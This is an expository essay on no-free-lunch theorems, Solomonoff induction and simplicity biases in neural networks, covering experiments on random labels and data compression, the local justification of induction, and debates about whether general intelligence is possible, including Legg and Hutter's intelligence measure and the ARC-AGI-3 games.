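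Suppose a universal computer works normally only if its program begins with a thousand 0s, and otherwise copies the program's bits to the output. This computer can still run everything, so Solomonoff induction on it is as universal as on any other machine. But a random program almost never begins with a thousand 0s, so the prior is almost the same as one for fair coin tosses. After *n* entries of the street lamp's record, the copying programs that fit have a combined weight of about 1/2ⁿ. The lamp's own program is now 1,100 bits long and has a weight of 1/2¹¹⁰⁰. The learner therefore keeps predicting roughly 50% for about 1,100 entries, by which time the lamp has repeated its pattern 366 times.

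The engineer could have replaced the copying with any other forecasting rule, such as "every run ends", and could have asked for a million 0s instead of a thousand. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved in 2015 that the problem is quite general. According to Ebtekar and colleagues, their result shows that a universal prior can spread its probability in any way over the sequences of a given finite length.

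A learner that only predicts will eventually recover, but Leike and Hutter showed that a learner that acts may not. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that predicts by Solomonoff induction and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. If the computer used to define its prior is badly chosen, AIXI can give high probability to environments in which any departure from a fixed routine leads to zero reward forever. As long as the routine earns a modest reward, AIXI keeps to it and never finds out whether the danger is real.

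Sterkenburg concludes from this freedom of choice that it is unclear what simplicity adds to the explanation of why Solomonoff induction does well. The method is often presented as a mathematical form of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer simple hypotheses. Its regret is limited, however, only because it gives every rival some positive weight. We get the same family of learners if we feed the universal computer random bits from almost any computable source instead of fair coin tosses, and with other sources the neat link between short programs and high weights disappears.

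Advocates often answer that Solomonoff induction is an ideal for real systems to approximate. Sterkenburg replies that *any* computable method approximates it, given a suitable choice of computer and limits on running time. The advice to approximate it therefore amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible, and every approximation loses the universality that made the ideal attractive. Some researchers have linked Solomonoff's prior to neural networks' preference for simple functions, but Sterkenburg thinks it is more useful to ask which kinds of data that preference suits.

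If incomputable learners are acceptable, Sterkenburg sees little reason to choose Solomonoff's. The mixture over all computable forecasters also learns every computable pattern, and its probabilities add up to 1.

### What a rival already knows

Ebtekar and colleagues agree that simplicity depends on the language, so they give up on absolute simplicity and favour methods that are *accessible* to the learner. They equip the universal computer with everything the learner already has, including its software, stored data and internet connection, and call this the learner's *information vantage point*. A method is accessible if a short program can produce it from that vantage point. A state-of-the-art forecasting system may take up gigabytes but still be accessible, because a short command can download it. A forecaster with next year's sports results written into its code isn't accessible to anyone.

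In the example on the numbers 0 to 18, the first observation was that 4 goes to 4. It is easy to write a program that picks *f*(*x*) = *x* at this point. To single out the odd-looking cubic that early, someone would already have to know the equivalent of the other two observations. So for us, the plain rule was available much sooner than the cubic.

The main theorem compares Solomonoff induction from a given vantage point with any rival forecaster. The learner's regret is at most the number of bits that the rival's code would save it in describing the data, plus a constant. The proof is short:

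1. If the learner had the rival's code, a short program could run it. With the code, Solomonoff induction would therefore give the data at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the rival gives them.
2. Having the learner's own information as well could reduce this probability by at most another fixed fraction, because a short program can ignore it.
3. The regret is the logarithm of the rival's probability divided by the learner's. By the first two steps, this is at most the logarithm of (the learner's probability *with* the rival's code) divided by (its probability *without* the code), plus a constant. The logarithm of that ratio is the number of bits the code saves.

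Suppose the data are a thousand fair coin tosses, and a rival's code contains the results of fifty of them. The rival can beat the learner by about 50 bits. Another rival's code contains a billion random bits that have nothing to do with the tosses. The ordinary mixture bound would allow a regret of about a billion bits, because such a long program has a tiny weight. The new theorem limits the regret to a constant, because those billion bits don't help describe the data.

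Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no short program, even one that makes random choices, can be expected to create a rival with much additional information about the data. Somebody could write a billion forecasters with different guesses about the fifty tosses, and one might be mostly right. But picking out that forecaster takes about 30 bits of information, which nobody has before the tosses. Ebtekar and colleagues note that access to the Library of Babel, Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library of all possible 410-page books, would be useless for the same reason. It contains next year's newspapers, but directions to them would be as long as the newspapers.

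This improves on the older defence of Solomonoff induction. It explains why the many possible better learners are not a problem, because the ones that would do much better contain information that we don't have. It also makes the question of which computer to use much less serious, since a learner with access to a more suitable computer can include that computer in the vantage point.

The constant still depends on the underlying machine. On the awkward engineer's computer, a program needs a thousand 0s before it can read the stored data, so the constant is at least about a thousand bits. Ebtekar and colleagues correctly say that one can choose the machine so that all the constants are small. Someone still has to make that choice, although choosing a sensible machine is much easier than choosing a prior for the whole world.

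The theorem is also about a learner that nobody can run. For any learner that can be run, some other program that takes about as long can make the opposite predictions on the record on which it fails, so the learner's regret grows without limit. Ebtekar and colleagues present their learner as a standard for unlimited computing time and leave the trade-off between time and data to other work. They also don't promise accurate predictions. If the lamp's timer changes without warning, the learner will be wrong, but so will every rival that had no advance information about it.

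### Justifying a method for a given model

The philosopher John Norton argues that all induction is local, which would make the search for one general learner a mistake. If a few samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C, we can safely conclude that other samples will too, but it would be rash to draw the same kind of conclusion about wax. The two inferences have the same form, so no general rule of inference can explain why only one of them is good. The difference comes from facts about the materials. Bismuth is a chemical element, and samples of an element usually share their melting point, while "wax" is a name for many different mixtures.

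Sterkenburg and Grünwald make a related argument about learning algorithms. The no-free-lunch theorems treat a learner as a rule whose only input is data, but many standard methods also take a *model*, a set of candidate rules that the user considers suitable for the problem. One such method picks the rule in the model that makes the fewest errors on the training data. Whichever model of finite VC dimension the user chooses, this method is guaranteed to come close to the best rule in it with high probability, given enough examples.

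The opposite method, which picks the rule with the *most* errors, doesn't have the same guarantee. With enough data it finds one of the worst rules in the model, whatever the model is. So we can have a good reason to prefer picking the rule with the fewest errors, even without knowing which environments are likely. The uniform average over all environments doesn't show this difference, because in almost all of them no rule in a small model is much better than any other on new cases.

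Whether the model contains a good rule is a separate question, which only knowledge of the subject can answer. That knowledge rests on earlier inductions. For example, we know by induction that samples of an element share a melting point. Hume's question about what justifies induction applies to those earlier inductions too, so the local view doesn't answer it.

The mixture bound fits this view well because it is also a guarantee relative to a list of rivals and their weights. Even the theorem about vantage points is relative, because two learners with different information have different ideals. Researchers still disagree about how far a general theory can help with the choice of model. Ebtekar and colleagues think that a single rule, weighting programs by their length as measured from the learner's vantage point, is the best way for the learner to use everything it knows. Sterkenburg answers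 that for any method we can run, we still have to find out which assumptions it makes and when they are appropriate.

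## Does the actual world have the regularities that learning needs?

A learner's assumptions can suit the world even if nobody can justify them in advance. Researchers have tested how well such assumptions fit by checking whether real problems resemble the average possible problem. The problems people have met so far clearly do not. It is harder to explain why those problems are regular, or to say whether the next one will be.

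### One network, two sets of labels

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained neural networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs of ten kinds of thing, such as cats, ships and trucks. They then gave every training photograph a random label and trained the same networks again with the same settings.

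| Network | Training accuracy (real / random labels) | Test accuracy, real labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 100% / 100% | 85.75% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 100% / 99.82% | 76.07% | 9.86% |
| Plain network with three hidden layers | 100% / 100% | 52.39% | 10.48% |

Guessing is right 10% of the time, so the networks trained on random labels learned nothing that helped with new photographs. Wolpert and Schaffer's uniform average amounts to assuming random labels. It correctly predicts the last column but fails completely for real labels. If the 10,000 test photographs had random labels, the first network would have had less than a one in 10⁶⁸⁰⁰ chance of getting 85.75% of them right.

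The networks and the training method were the same both times, so the difference must come from the labels. These networks easily fitted arbitrary labels, which was a problem for the standard explanation of why learning works, which relies on a family of rules too small to do that. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, one network learned 95.2% of about a million random labels from 1,000 categories. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with two layers and 2*n* + *d* adjustable numbers can fit any labels for *n* examples described by *d* numbers each. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs, that comes to 103,072 adjustable numbers, and the small Inception network has about 1.6 million.

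When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. A network can therefore use whatever regularity a data set has while memorising the rest. The photographs remain regular even when all the labels are random. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that networks trained this way still pick up some properties of the images, which can help or hinder them when they later learn from new photographs, depending on the conditions.

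### How far can we compress real data?

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, used compression to test whether real data sets could be uniform random draws. They compressed a large set of Amazon reviews and a large set of recorded speech with bzip2, an ordinary compression program, then shuffled each set and compressed it again.

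| Data | Compressed size | Compressed size after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 393.2 MB | 836.7 MB |
| Recorded speech | 8.36 GB | 9.69 GB |

Very few strings have short programs, so the chance that a string drawn uniformly at random would compress as well as the reviews did is below one in ten to the power of a billion. Shuffling keeps the contents but destroys the order, so the last column shows how much of the saving comes from order. Order cuts the size of the reviews by 53% but that of the speech by only 14%, although a program designed for sound would probably find more order in the speech.

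Learning to classify requires regularity in the labels, given the inputs. Goldblum and colleagues measured this regularity by using a trained network as a compression program. Listing the 50,000 training labels of CIFAR-10 takes about 166,000 bits. If a network always gives the right label a probability of one half, someone who has the network and the photographs needs only one more bit per label, or 50,000 bits in total. The code that defines the network and decodes the labels takes about 20,000 bits. The labels are compressible if the network's adjustable numbers fit into less than the remaining 96,000 bits.

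Goldblum and colleagues restricted each image network so that a few thousand rounded numbers determined everything else in it. With these networks, they compressed the labels of CIFAR-10 and of most of the other data sets they tried. They also proved that on uniformly random labels, with high probability, no network small compared with the data can do noticeably better than guessing. The networks in the random-label experiment could memorise their labels because their 1.6 million adjustable numbers can store far more than the 166,000 bits in the labels.

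In their most surprising test, Goldblum and colleagues trained a small image network on tables of data about subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, after turning each column into a pixel. Image networks are built on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Neighbouring pixels in the converted tables have no special connection, but the network still predicted new cases well.

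They could also prove limits on its error. If a description of *K* bits is enough to specify a network, then with 95% confidence its error on new cases exceeds its training error by at most about

√[(*K* × ln 2 + ln 20) / 2*n*],

where *n* is the number of training examples. With 10,000 bits and 100,000 examples, this is 19 percentage points. The limit assumes that the new cases come from the same source as the old ones, so it can't establish that they do.

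Large and small data sets often seem to need different learners, but Goldblum and colleagues found that one combined learner could handle both. A small image network scored 93.8% on CIFAR-10 and 69.8% on ImageNet, while a large one scored 72.0% and 81.1%. A combination that relied on the large network only as far as the data required scored 93.9% and 81.1%. (On CIFAR-100, another small collection, it scored 72.0%, about three points below the small network alone.)

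Goldblum and colleagues used language models to look for a bias towards simplicity. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, gave much lower probabilities to number sequences that needed longer formulas. This bias could have come from the huge amount of human text GPT-3 was trained on, so they also tested GPT-2, an earlier model, before and after training. Each version produced 100,000 sequences of a hundred 0s and 1s, and they measured the length of the shortest pattern that would generate each sequence by repetition. For the street lamp's record, that length is 3.

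| Source of the sequences | Average length of the shortest pattern |
|---|---|
| Fair coin | 98.36 |
| Three sizes of GPT-2 before training | 97.99 to 98.00 |
| Smallest GPT-2 after training | 60.81 |
| Largest GPT-2 after training | 46.34 |

The untrained networks are biased towards repetition, and with 100,000 sequences there is no doubt that the bias is real. But it shortens the average pattern by less than half an entry, while training shortens the pattern by roughly another 37 to 52 entries. This resembles the toy model of evolution, where selection turned a slight initial bias into a strong one.

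### Changing the bias instead of the labels

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, changed the network's bias and kept the data fixed, the reverse of the random-label experiment. They used functions with seven yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output. This is the oatmeal problem with seven features instead of three, so there are 128 kinds of bowl and about 3 × 10³⁸ possible functions. A learner saw 64 kinds and had to predict the other 64. About 18 quintillion functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picked one of them at random did no better than chance.

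Mingard and colleagues measured a network's bias before training by setting its adjustable numbers at random 100 million times and recording which function it computed each time. They approximated each function's Kolmogorov complexity by how far a standard compression method could shorten its list of 128 outputs. A typical simple function came up far more often than a typical complex one. Roughly, each extra bit of complexity halves a function's probability but doubles the number of functions at that level. These effects cancel, so the network is about as likely to compute a function of low complexity as one of high complexity.

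A somewhat weaker bias is much less useful. Suppose a function's probability halves only with every two extra bits. The 100-bit functions together are then about a trillion times as likely as the 20-bit functions together, because there are so many more of them.

Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias by drawing the network's initial numbers from a wider range. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but this no longer offset the greater number of complex ones. The network with the weaker bias made many more mistakes on the 64 unseen kinds when the true function was simple, and both networks did badly when it was very complex. Averaged over all possible functions, the two networks and the random picker would do equally well, as the no-free-lunch theorems require.

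In another test, they ruled out all functions above a chosen level of complexity. Even the random picker did fairly well if the limit matched the true function's complexity, and its error grew in proportion as they raised the limit. The limit made little difference to the network with the strong bias, since it rarely learned overly complex functions.

The same pattern appeared when Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 handwritten digits and on 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-10. Networks with a weaker bias towards simplicity made more errors, and for the digits their disadvantage shrank when a quarter or half of the training labels were wrong. This evidence is less direct because nobody can list all the functions on photographs. Also, drawing a network's initial numbers from a wider range, which weakens the bias, may have other effects.

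### Practising on random programs

If real data resemble the output of short programs, then training a network on the output of random programs should help prepare it for real data before it has seen any. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on the output of a universal computer running such programs. They hoped the networks would learn to approximate Solomonoff induction, and concluded that this data can teach networks general prediction strategies.

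The output of random programs is better training data than purely random data. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) describes a fully random signal as "among the least valuable data to learn from", but explains that running it through a computer makes it more useful. Text that a monkey types at random has no patterns. If a computer runs that text as a program, though, some of it will happen to form loops, which produce repeating output.

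A network still learns very little from many random programs, such as those that print the same symbol forever. Cowsik and colleagues, in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026), therefore use a second network to write the programs. According to *PRECOCIAL* (2026), a paper on a related method, this second network learns by trial and error to write programs whose output is at the limit of what the first network can learn. The programming language has only a few instructions, which change bytes on a tape, repeat steps, and read or print bytes. Every string of instructions runs without an error. The first network receives only the programs' output, with no human text or images.

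*PRECOCIAL* describes a growing body of work in which training on structured artificial data gives networks biases that carry over to natural tasks. The benefit seems to be mainly a head start, which *PRECOCIAL* notes is also most of what networks gain from practising on real data. For instance, object detectors that had practised on ImageNet did no better in the end than detectors that started from scratch and trained for longer. Practice helps most when data for the final task are scarce.

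Even a head start from practice is evidence about the world, because no kind of practice would help on average if real tasks were typical of all possible tasks. The evidence is weaker when real tasks influence the choice of practice data, as they do in *PRECOCIAL*, which searches for programs whose output best prepares a network for later tasks. The choice of programming language matters too. On the awkward engineer's computer, which copies nearly every program straight to the output, random programs would almost always produce random output. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes an ideal learner that would also work out which universal computer suits its data, but no one can run such a learner.

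### Simple laws

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, look to physics to explain why real data are regular. There are 256 to the power of a million possible greyscale photographs with a million pixels and 256 shades, so a table giving the probability that each shows a cat would have vastly more entries than the universe has atoms. Yet networks with only thousands or millions of adjustable numbers can tell cats from dogs.

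Lin and colleagues argue that the laws of physics provide the regularities that learning needs. In physicists' formulas for a system's energy, each term usually multiplies no more than four quantities. Things directly affect only what is close to them, and the same laws hold in different places and at different times.

A recording of air pressure at 1,000 successive moments shows how much these properties help. Suppose the logarithm of a recording's probability is a quadratic formula in the 1,000 pressures. A general formula of this kind has 501,501 coefficients. If only neighbouring moments interact directly, 2,000 are left, and if the formula is also the same at every moment, only 3 are left. (The last two figures leave out terms with a single pressure, which vanish if we measure pressure from its average.)

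Complicated data can also come from a chain of simple steps. In another of their examples, about ten numbers, such as the density of dark matter, determine the statistics of how matter clumped in the early universe. The clumping shaped the faint radiation that still reaches us, and a satellite's record of that radiation contains about 10¹² numbers. A network with many layers can work backwards through such a chain one step at a time.

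Lin and colleagues acknowledge that simple laws can produce very messy data if we observe only some of the variables, or scrambled combinations of them. They expect text, music and drawings to resemble natural data more than they resemble random functions, but offer no measurements. They also point out that cryptographers deliberately produce patterns that look random. A computer that encrypts a message obeys the same simple laws as everything else, and the encryption program may be short, but a learner without the key may find no patterns it can use.

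Schmidhuber's counting argument showed that most training sets contain no clues about their test sets, but he has also suggested that a short program might compute our whole universe. That would be a very strong regularity, but it wouldn't make every part of the universe regular. A short program can print all the binary strings of length 1,000 in order, yet hardly any of those strings are compressible on their own. Knowing that a short program printed the whole list wouldn't help anyone predict the second half of one string from the first.

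### The questions people ask

A learning problem consists of a question as well as data, and the laws of physics don't determine which question we ask. We can ask whether a photograph shows a cat, or whether it has an odd number of dark pixels. Changing one pixel almost never affects whether the photograph shows a cat, but it can change whether the number of dark pixels is odd, so looking at similar photographs doesn't help answer the second question.

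*Why and When Can Deep -- but Not Shallow -- Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality* (2016) makes this point about images in general. It suggests that not all questions about the physical world are local, and that local methods are instead good enough for the problems that mattered in evolution. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) likewise treats the task as part of what needs explaining, and names locality and compositionality (building complex things from simpler parts) as the two main structures that deep learning exploits.

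People also influence how regular their data are. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, consider the idea that data sets contain simple patterns partly because of how scientists collect, classify and organise them. They think this explains less for language, because the builders of language models mostly gather what people have already written.

It is hard to say what share of the world's problems are learnable. Researchers seldom publish data sets that nothing can be learned from, so the ones in these experiments are a biased sample. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not hold for every data set.

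### What past regularity can justify

The compression test rules out a uniform draw about as firmly as any test could, but it can't show that the regularity will continue. Goodman's problem about emeralds applies to reviews too. "Always in human language" and "in human language until the end of this year, and random strings from then on" fit the reviews written so far equally well.

Ebtekar and colleagues showed, by counting whole problems, that past regular problems can't be the ultimate reason to expect another one. Appealing to physics doesn't avoid this difficulty, because our reason to expect the same laws tomorrow is that they have held until now.

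Sterkenburg and colleagues raise a separate difficulty. If we infer from the success of machine learning that the world is simple, we can't then use that simplicity to explain the success without some independent support for it. They think the bare claim that the world is simple explains little. Lin and colleagues' account is better in this respect, because physicists established that interactions are local long before anyone trained a large network, and the account specifies which structure a network uses.

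Another option is to stop looking for a justification. The philosopher E. K. Chen, whom Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss, proposes as a basic principle of reasoning that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. Chen accepts that nothing deeper supports the principle, but argues that we need some such principle to explain how induction works at all. This position is consistent, but someone who adopted the opposite principle could defend it in the same way.

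Everyone already expects some patterns to continue. Given that expectation, the experiments still help us find out which patterns are common and which learners suit them.

### Simple in which language?

The experiments use different measures of simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues used bzip2, arithmetic formulas and repeating patterns, and Mingard and colleagues compressed a list of outputs written in a fixed order. The choice of measure matters because any bias favours short descriptions in some language, as Ebtekar and colleagues noted.

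The results are still informative, because the researchers did not invent a new language for each data set. The engineers who wrote bzip2 had never seen those reviews, and nobody designed image networks to predict airline delays. The experiments therefore show a real match between the data and existing tools, but not that the data are simple in any absolute sense. A good explanation of this match would have to cover both the tools and the data.

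### Is it Occam's razor?

Mingard and colleagues say in the title of their article that networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor, and several other researchers use the same phrase. Sterkenburg and colleagues think the phrase is misleading. They criticize a popular explanation of *benign interpolation*, which is when a learner fits its training data perfectly and still does well on new cases.

Older theory can't explain why networks that fit their training data perfectly can still generalise well. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong at random. A network that fits every training label has zero training error, but its error on new labels must be at least 10%, because the random mistakes can't be predicted. No theory can then guarantee a gap of less than 10 points between the two errors, however much data there is. The popular explanation is that many functions fit the training data perfectly, training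 tends to find a simple one, and simple functions generalise well.

Sterkenburg and colleagues object to the last step. The older theorems are about the simplicity of a *family* of rules (its low VC dimension), not of the individual rules in it, so the family of odd-looking cubics had the same guarantee as the straight lines. The new explanation is about the simplicity of a single function, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem that connects this to low error on new cases. They think the explanation now relies on the word "simplicity" instead of a theorem.

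The limit that Goldblum and colleagues proved for networks with short descriptions looks like such a theorem. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that limits of this type are tight only if functions with short descriptions fit the data, which is an assumption about the problem. I think they are right, because the same formula would hold if we chose a language in which the odd-looking cubics have the shortest descriptions. Its guarantees would then be strong in an environment full of odd-looking cubics and useless in ours.

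Mingard and colleagues' results fit this criticism better than their title does. The strong bias towards simplicity helped when the true function was simple but not when it was very complex, so its usefulness depended on how well it matched the problem.

Damien Teney and colleagues argued in 2025 that a bias towards simplicity is not useful everywhere. They found the bias of standard networks nearly ideal for classifying images but not for learning from tables. This is consistent with Goldblum and colleagues' success with tables, because a network can do much better than guessing without having the best bias for the task.

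Some researchers now look for explanations that apply to one kind of data at a time. Robert Batterman and James Woodward argue that networks succeed on photographs because real photographs have a particular statistical structure, including correlations among many pixels and patterns that recur at different scales. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this kind of explanation a retreat because it gives up on a general principle, and they doubt that "simplicity" is the right word for the structure it describes. Batterman and Woodward leave open whether other kinds of data show the same scaling.

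## Do the theorems rule out general intelligence?

No learner is best in every environment, and a bias that suits photographs may not suit tables of data. Some people conclude that general intelligence is impossible, or that the term is meaningless. Whether they are right depends on which environments a system must handle to count as general, and on whether it must be the best in each of them or only learn to do well.

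### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, two well-known AI researchers publicly disagreed about this. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, although human intelligence is highly specialised. He said our impression that we are general is "simply an illusion". His example was chess, which people play badly compared with computers because we can't search through or remember enough possible moves.

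Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that, because of the no-free-lunch theorems, any practical, finite system must specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he argued that, in theory, the architecture of a general system can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and large AI models are approximately such systems. As for chess, he was more impressed that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented it at all.

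Hassabis's theoretical claim conflates running a program with finding the right one from data. A universal computer can run any program, so a person with enough paper and patience can carry out any computation once given the instructions. Finding the right program is harder. By Putnam's argument, any fixed learning program fails to learn some computable record, however much time, memory and data it has. The claim is therefore true of what someone could teach such a system, but not of everything the system would have to learn on its own.

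The chess example is also inconclusive. Computers play far better than the former world champion Magnus Carlsen, but he did learn to play. People can be general in the sense that they can learn very many things, even if they aren't the best possible learners of any of them.

### The case for specialists

LeCun and three colleagues make a fuller argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., February 2026). They reject two reasons for calling people general. The first is that an educated adult can do many kinds of things, such as walking, planning and thinking abstractly. They reply that evolution gave us these abilities because they mattered for survival. The second is that a person can train for almost any occupation, to which they object that no amount of training would make someone play chess like a computer or echolocate like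 a bat.

They reply to Hassabis that even if brains are roughly universal computers, limits on memory, time and attention confine us to a tiny fraction of possible problems. A simple count supports this. A system with a trillion bits of memory has at most 2 to the power of a trillion states, so it can store at most that many functions. Fifty yes-or-no features allow 2 to the power of 1.1 quadrillion functions, so the system can store almost none of them. But the count gives every function equal weight, and almost all the ones the system can't store are patternless tables of answers that nobody would want to learn.

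Goldfeder and colleagues think that a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be feasible, consistent and measurable. They argue that the no-free-lunch theorems make "literally anything computable" infeasible as a goal, and that a definition limited to human abilities or paid work isn't really about generality. They instead propose *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, which a system would have if it could adapt to exceed people at any task they can do, and also adapt to useful tasks they can't do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new tasks.

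Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialised systems to lead progress in AI, and they conclude that we should use different systems for tasks as different as predicting protein structures and folding laundry. Their best example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which made dramatic progress by concentrating on that one problem. They also point out that training one network on several tasks can make it worse at some of them if the tasks compete for the network's capacity. Some large models avoid this by sending different inputs to different specialised parts. Planning is another reason to specialise. Planning problems quickly become intractable in the worst case, but an agent that handles only certain kinds of environment may never meet the worst case.

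These are reasonable points about limited resources, but they don't follow from the no-free-lunch theorems. A specialist does no better than a generalist when performance is averaged equally over all environments. AlphaFold's advantage comes from regularities in proteins, and the theorems imply only that worse performance in other environments offsets it, which could all be environments that nobody will ever meet.

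Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system with a fixed amount of energy, divided among infinitely many tasks, would have almost none for each. This assumes that work on one task doesn't help with the others. In the example based on Baxter's theory, learning a hundred tasks with shared features took only about 10% more data in total than learning one. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning one task can help with related ones. Much of the dispute is therefore about how closely useful tasks are related, which we can find out only by experiment.

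Goldfeder and colleagues' own measure also depends on a choice of tasks. Across all possible yes-or-no histories, every learner produces the same set of patterns of correct and incorrect predictions, so no learner adapts faster than another on average. They avoid this by counting only tasks with "utility", which they leave undefined. A system that met their definition would also be what many people already mean by a general intelligence. They anticipate the objection that they are arguing about words, and answer that words matter a great deal when they define the goal of a whole field.

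### A score for every agent

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter had tried to define intelligence for any agent, whether human, animal or machine. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from an informal definition: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To make this exact, they imagine an agent that repeatedly chooses an action and then receives an observation and a reward. Let *V* be its expected total reward in an environment, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let *K* be the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. Then

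intelligence = the sum, over all computable environments, of 2⁻ᴷ × *V*.

An environment with a 10-bit program therefore counts as much as 1,024 environments with 20-bit programs. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the same universal computer defines both AIXI and the score.

The choice of computer can reverse a ranking. For example, if only three environments matter, it can determine whether an agent that is perfect in one of them ranks above an all-rounder that gets half the reward in all three.

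| Environment | Shortest program on computer A | Shortest program on computer B | Specialist's reward | All-rounder's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 bits | 5 bits | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 5 bits | 2 bits | 0 | 0.5 |

The all-rounder scores 0.20 on both computers, while the specialist scores 0.25 on computer A and 0.03 on computer B.

Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, showed that a universal computer can be chosen so that a single environment determines almost the entire score. For any environment, such as a game against one particular chess opponent, we can build a universal computer that runs it when the program is the single digit 1, and runs any other program only if 21 zeros come first. The chosen environment then has a weight of one half, and all the others together have less than a millionth. A chess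 program that always beats this opponent scores at least 0.5, while an agent that always loses to this opponent but gets the maximum reward everywhere else scores less than 0.000001. Hibbard also describes an environment that gives AIXI no reward for as many opening steps as we like while rewarding some rival at every step. A computer that favours this environment could give the rival a higher score than even AIXI.

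The problem can remain even when all environments are weighted equally. Hibbard gave equal weight to environments with a fixed number of internal states, where the current state and the agent's action determine the next state, the observation and the reward. If no state can recur while the agent is being scored, every agent gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards.

For any state and action, the proof pairs each environment that gives a reward of 0 for that action in that state with an otherwise identical environment that gives a reward of 1. The agent visits the state at most once, so it cannot tell the two environments apart until it has acted. Each reward is therefore equally likely at every step, whatever the agent does. Hibbard comments that past behaviour then provides no information about future behaviour.

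Equal weights alone don't have this effect. Suppose an environment has a single state that keeps returning and two doors, each of which always gives 0 or always gives 1, with all four combinations equally likely. An agent that always uses the left door averages 1/2. An agent that tries the left door and switches permanently if it gets 0 averages 3/4 in the long run. The second agent can learn because the same state comes back, which is itself a regularity. Hibbard justifies ruling out repeated states with the second law of thermodynamics, according to which the universe never returns to exactly the same state. People learn anyway because new situations resemble old ones, but equal weights remove any link between resemblance and reward.

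A useful score therefore needs unequal weights, which somebody has to choose. Legg and Hutter appeal to Occam's razor to give more weight to environments with shorter programs, a justification that *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects. Hibbard objects that environments are like exam questions rather than answers. We may prefer short answers, but longer programs are harder questions and arguably deserve more weight, although with infinitely many environments the weights must eventually shrink towards zero. He suggests writing the environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical variables, and limiting how short or long they can be, so that they resemble the physical world. This makes the score less universal, but more likely to measure something we care about.

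### General over which environments?

People who argue about general intelligence may have any of three collections of environments in mind.

| A general system must do well in | Do the theorems rule it out? |
|---|---|
| All possible environments | Yes |
| All computable environments | Yes, for any system that is itself a program |
| The environments people meet | No |

If "general" means doing better than guessing when all possible environments are weighted equally, no general intelligence can exist. LeCun would be right about general intelligence in this sense, but Hassabis wasn't defending this definition.

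For computable environments, the relevant result is Putnam's argument that no program can learn every computable pattern. Goldfeder and colleagues instead cite Wolpert and Macready's theorem, which doesn't apply here because it averages equally over all functions on a finite set. Solomonoff induction does learn every computable pattern, with limited regret, but nobody can run it, and an agent based on it may still fall into traps. The theorems don't rule out a program with high *average* performance over computable environments, provided that the average gives some environments more weight than others.

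The theorems don't settle whether general intelligence is possible in the environments people meet. When the set of possible environments is restricted, one learner can even be the best in all of them. If the only possible environments are "every bowl is tasty" and "no bowl is tasty", no learner can do better than one that tastes one bowl and expects the rest to match. *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies* argues that the theorem has almost nothing to do with AGI, because inventing technology is very different from guessing the results of secret dice rolls. It points out that even a single AI that printed brilliant papers in every field of science every few minutes would be compatible with the theorem. That is correct, but the theorem also gives no reason to think anyone can build such an AI, and evidence for that has to come from real systems.

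### Games that nobody explains

One source of evidence is a set of small video games, new to the player, that the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* introduced in March 2026. (François Chollet, one of the designers, has also used no-free-lunch reasoning to argue against an intelligence explosion.) Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or select a cell, and has to work out the rules and even the goal by trying things. The foundation keeps most of the games private so that developers can't train on them.

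A system's score on each completed level is the number of actions a typical successful person takes divided by the number the system takes, with the result squared. A system that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more in the total. A total score of 1% can therefore mean that a system completed many levels but used far more actions than a person would.

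The foundation says people can solve all the games. Ten people tried each game, and a game was eligible only if at least two of them finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

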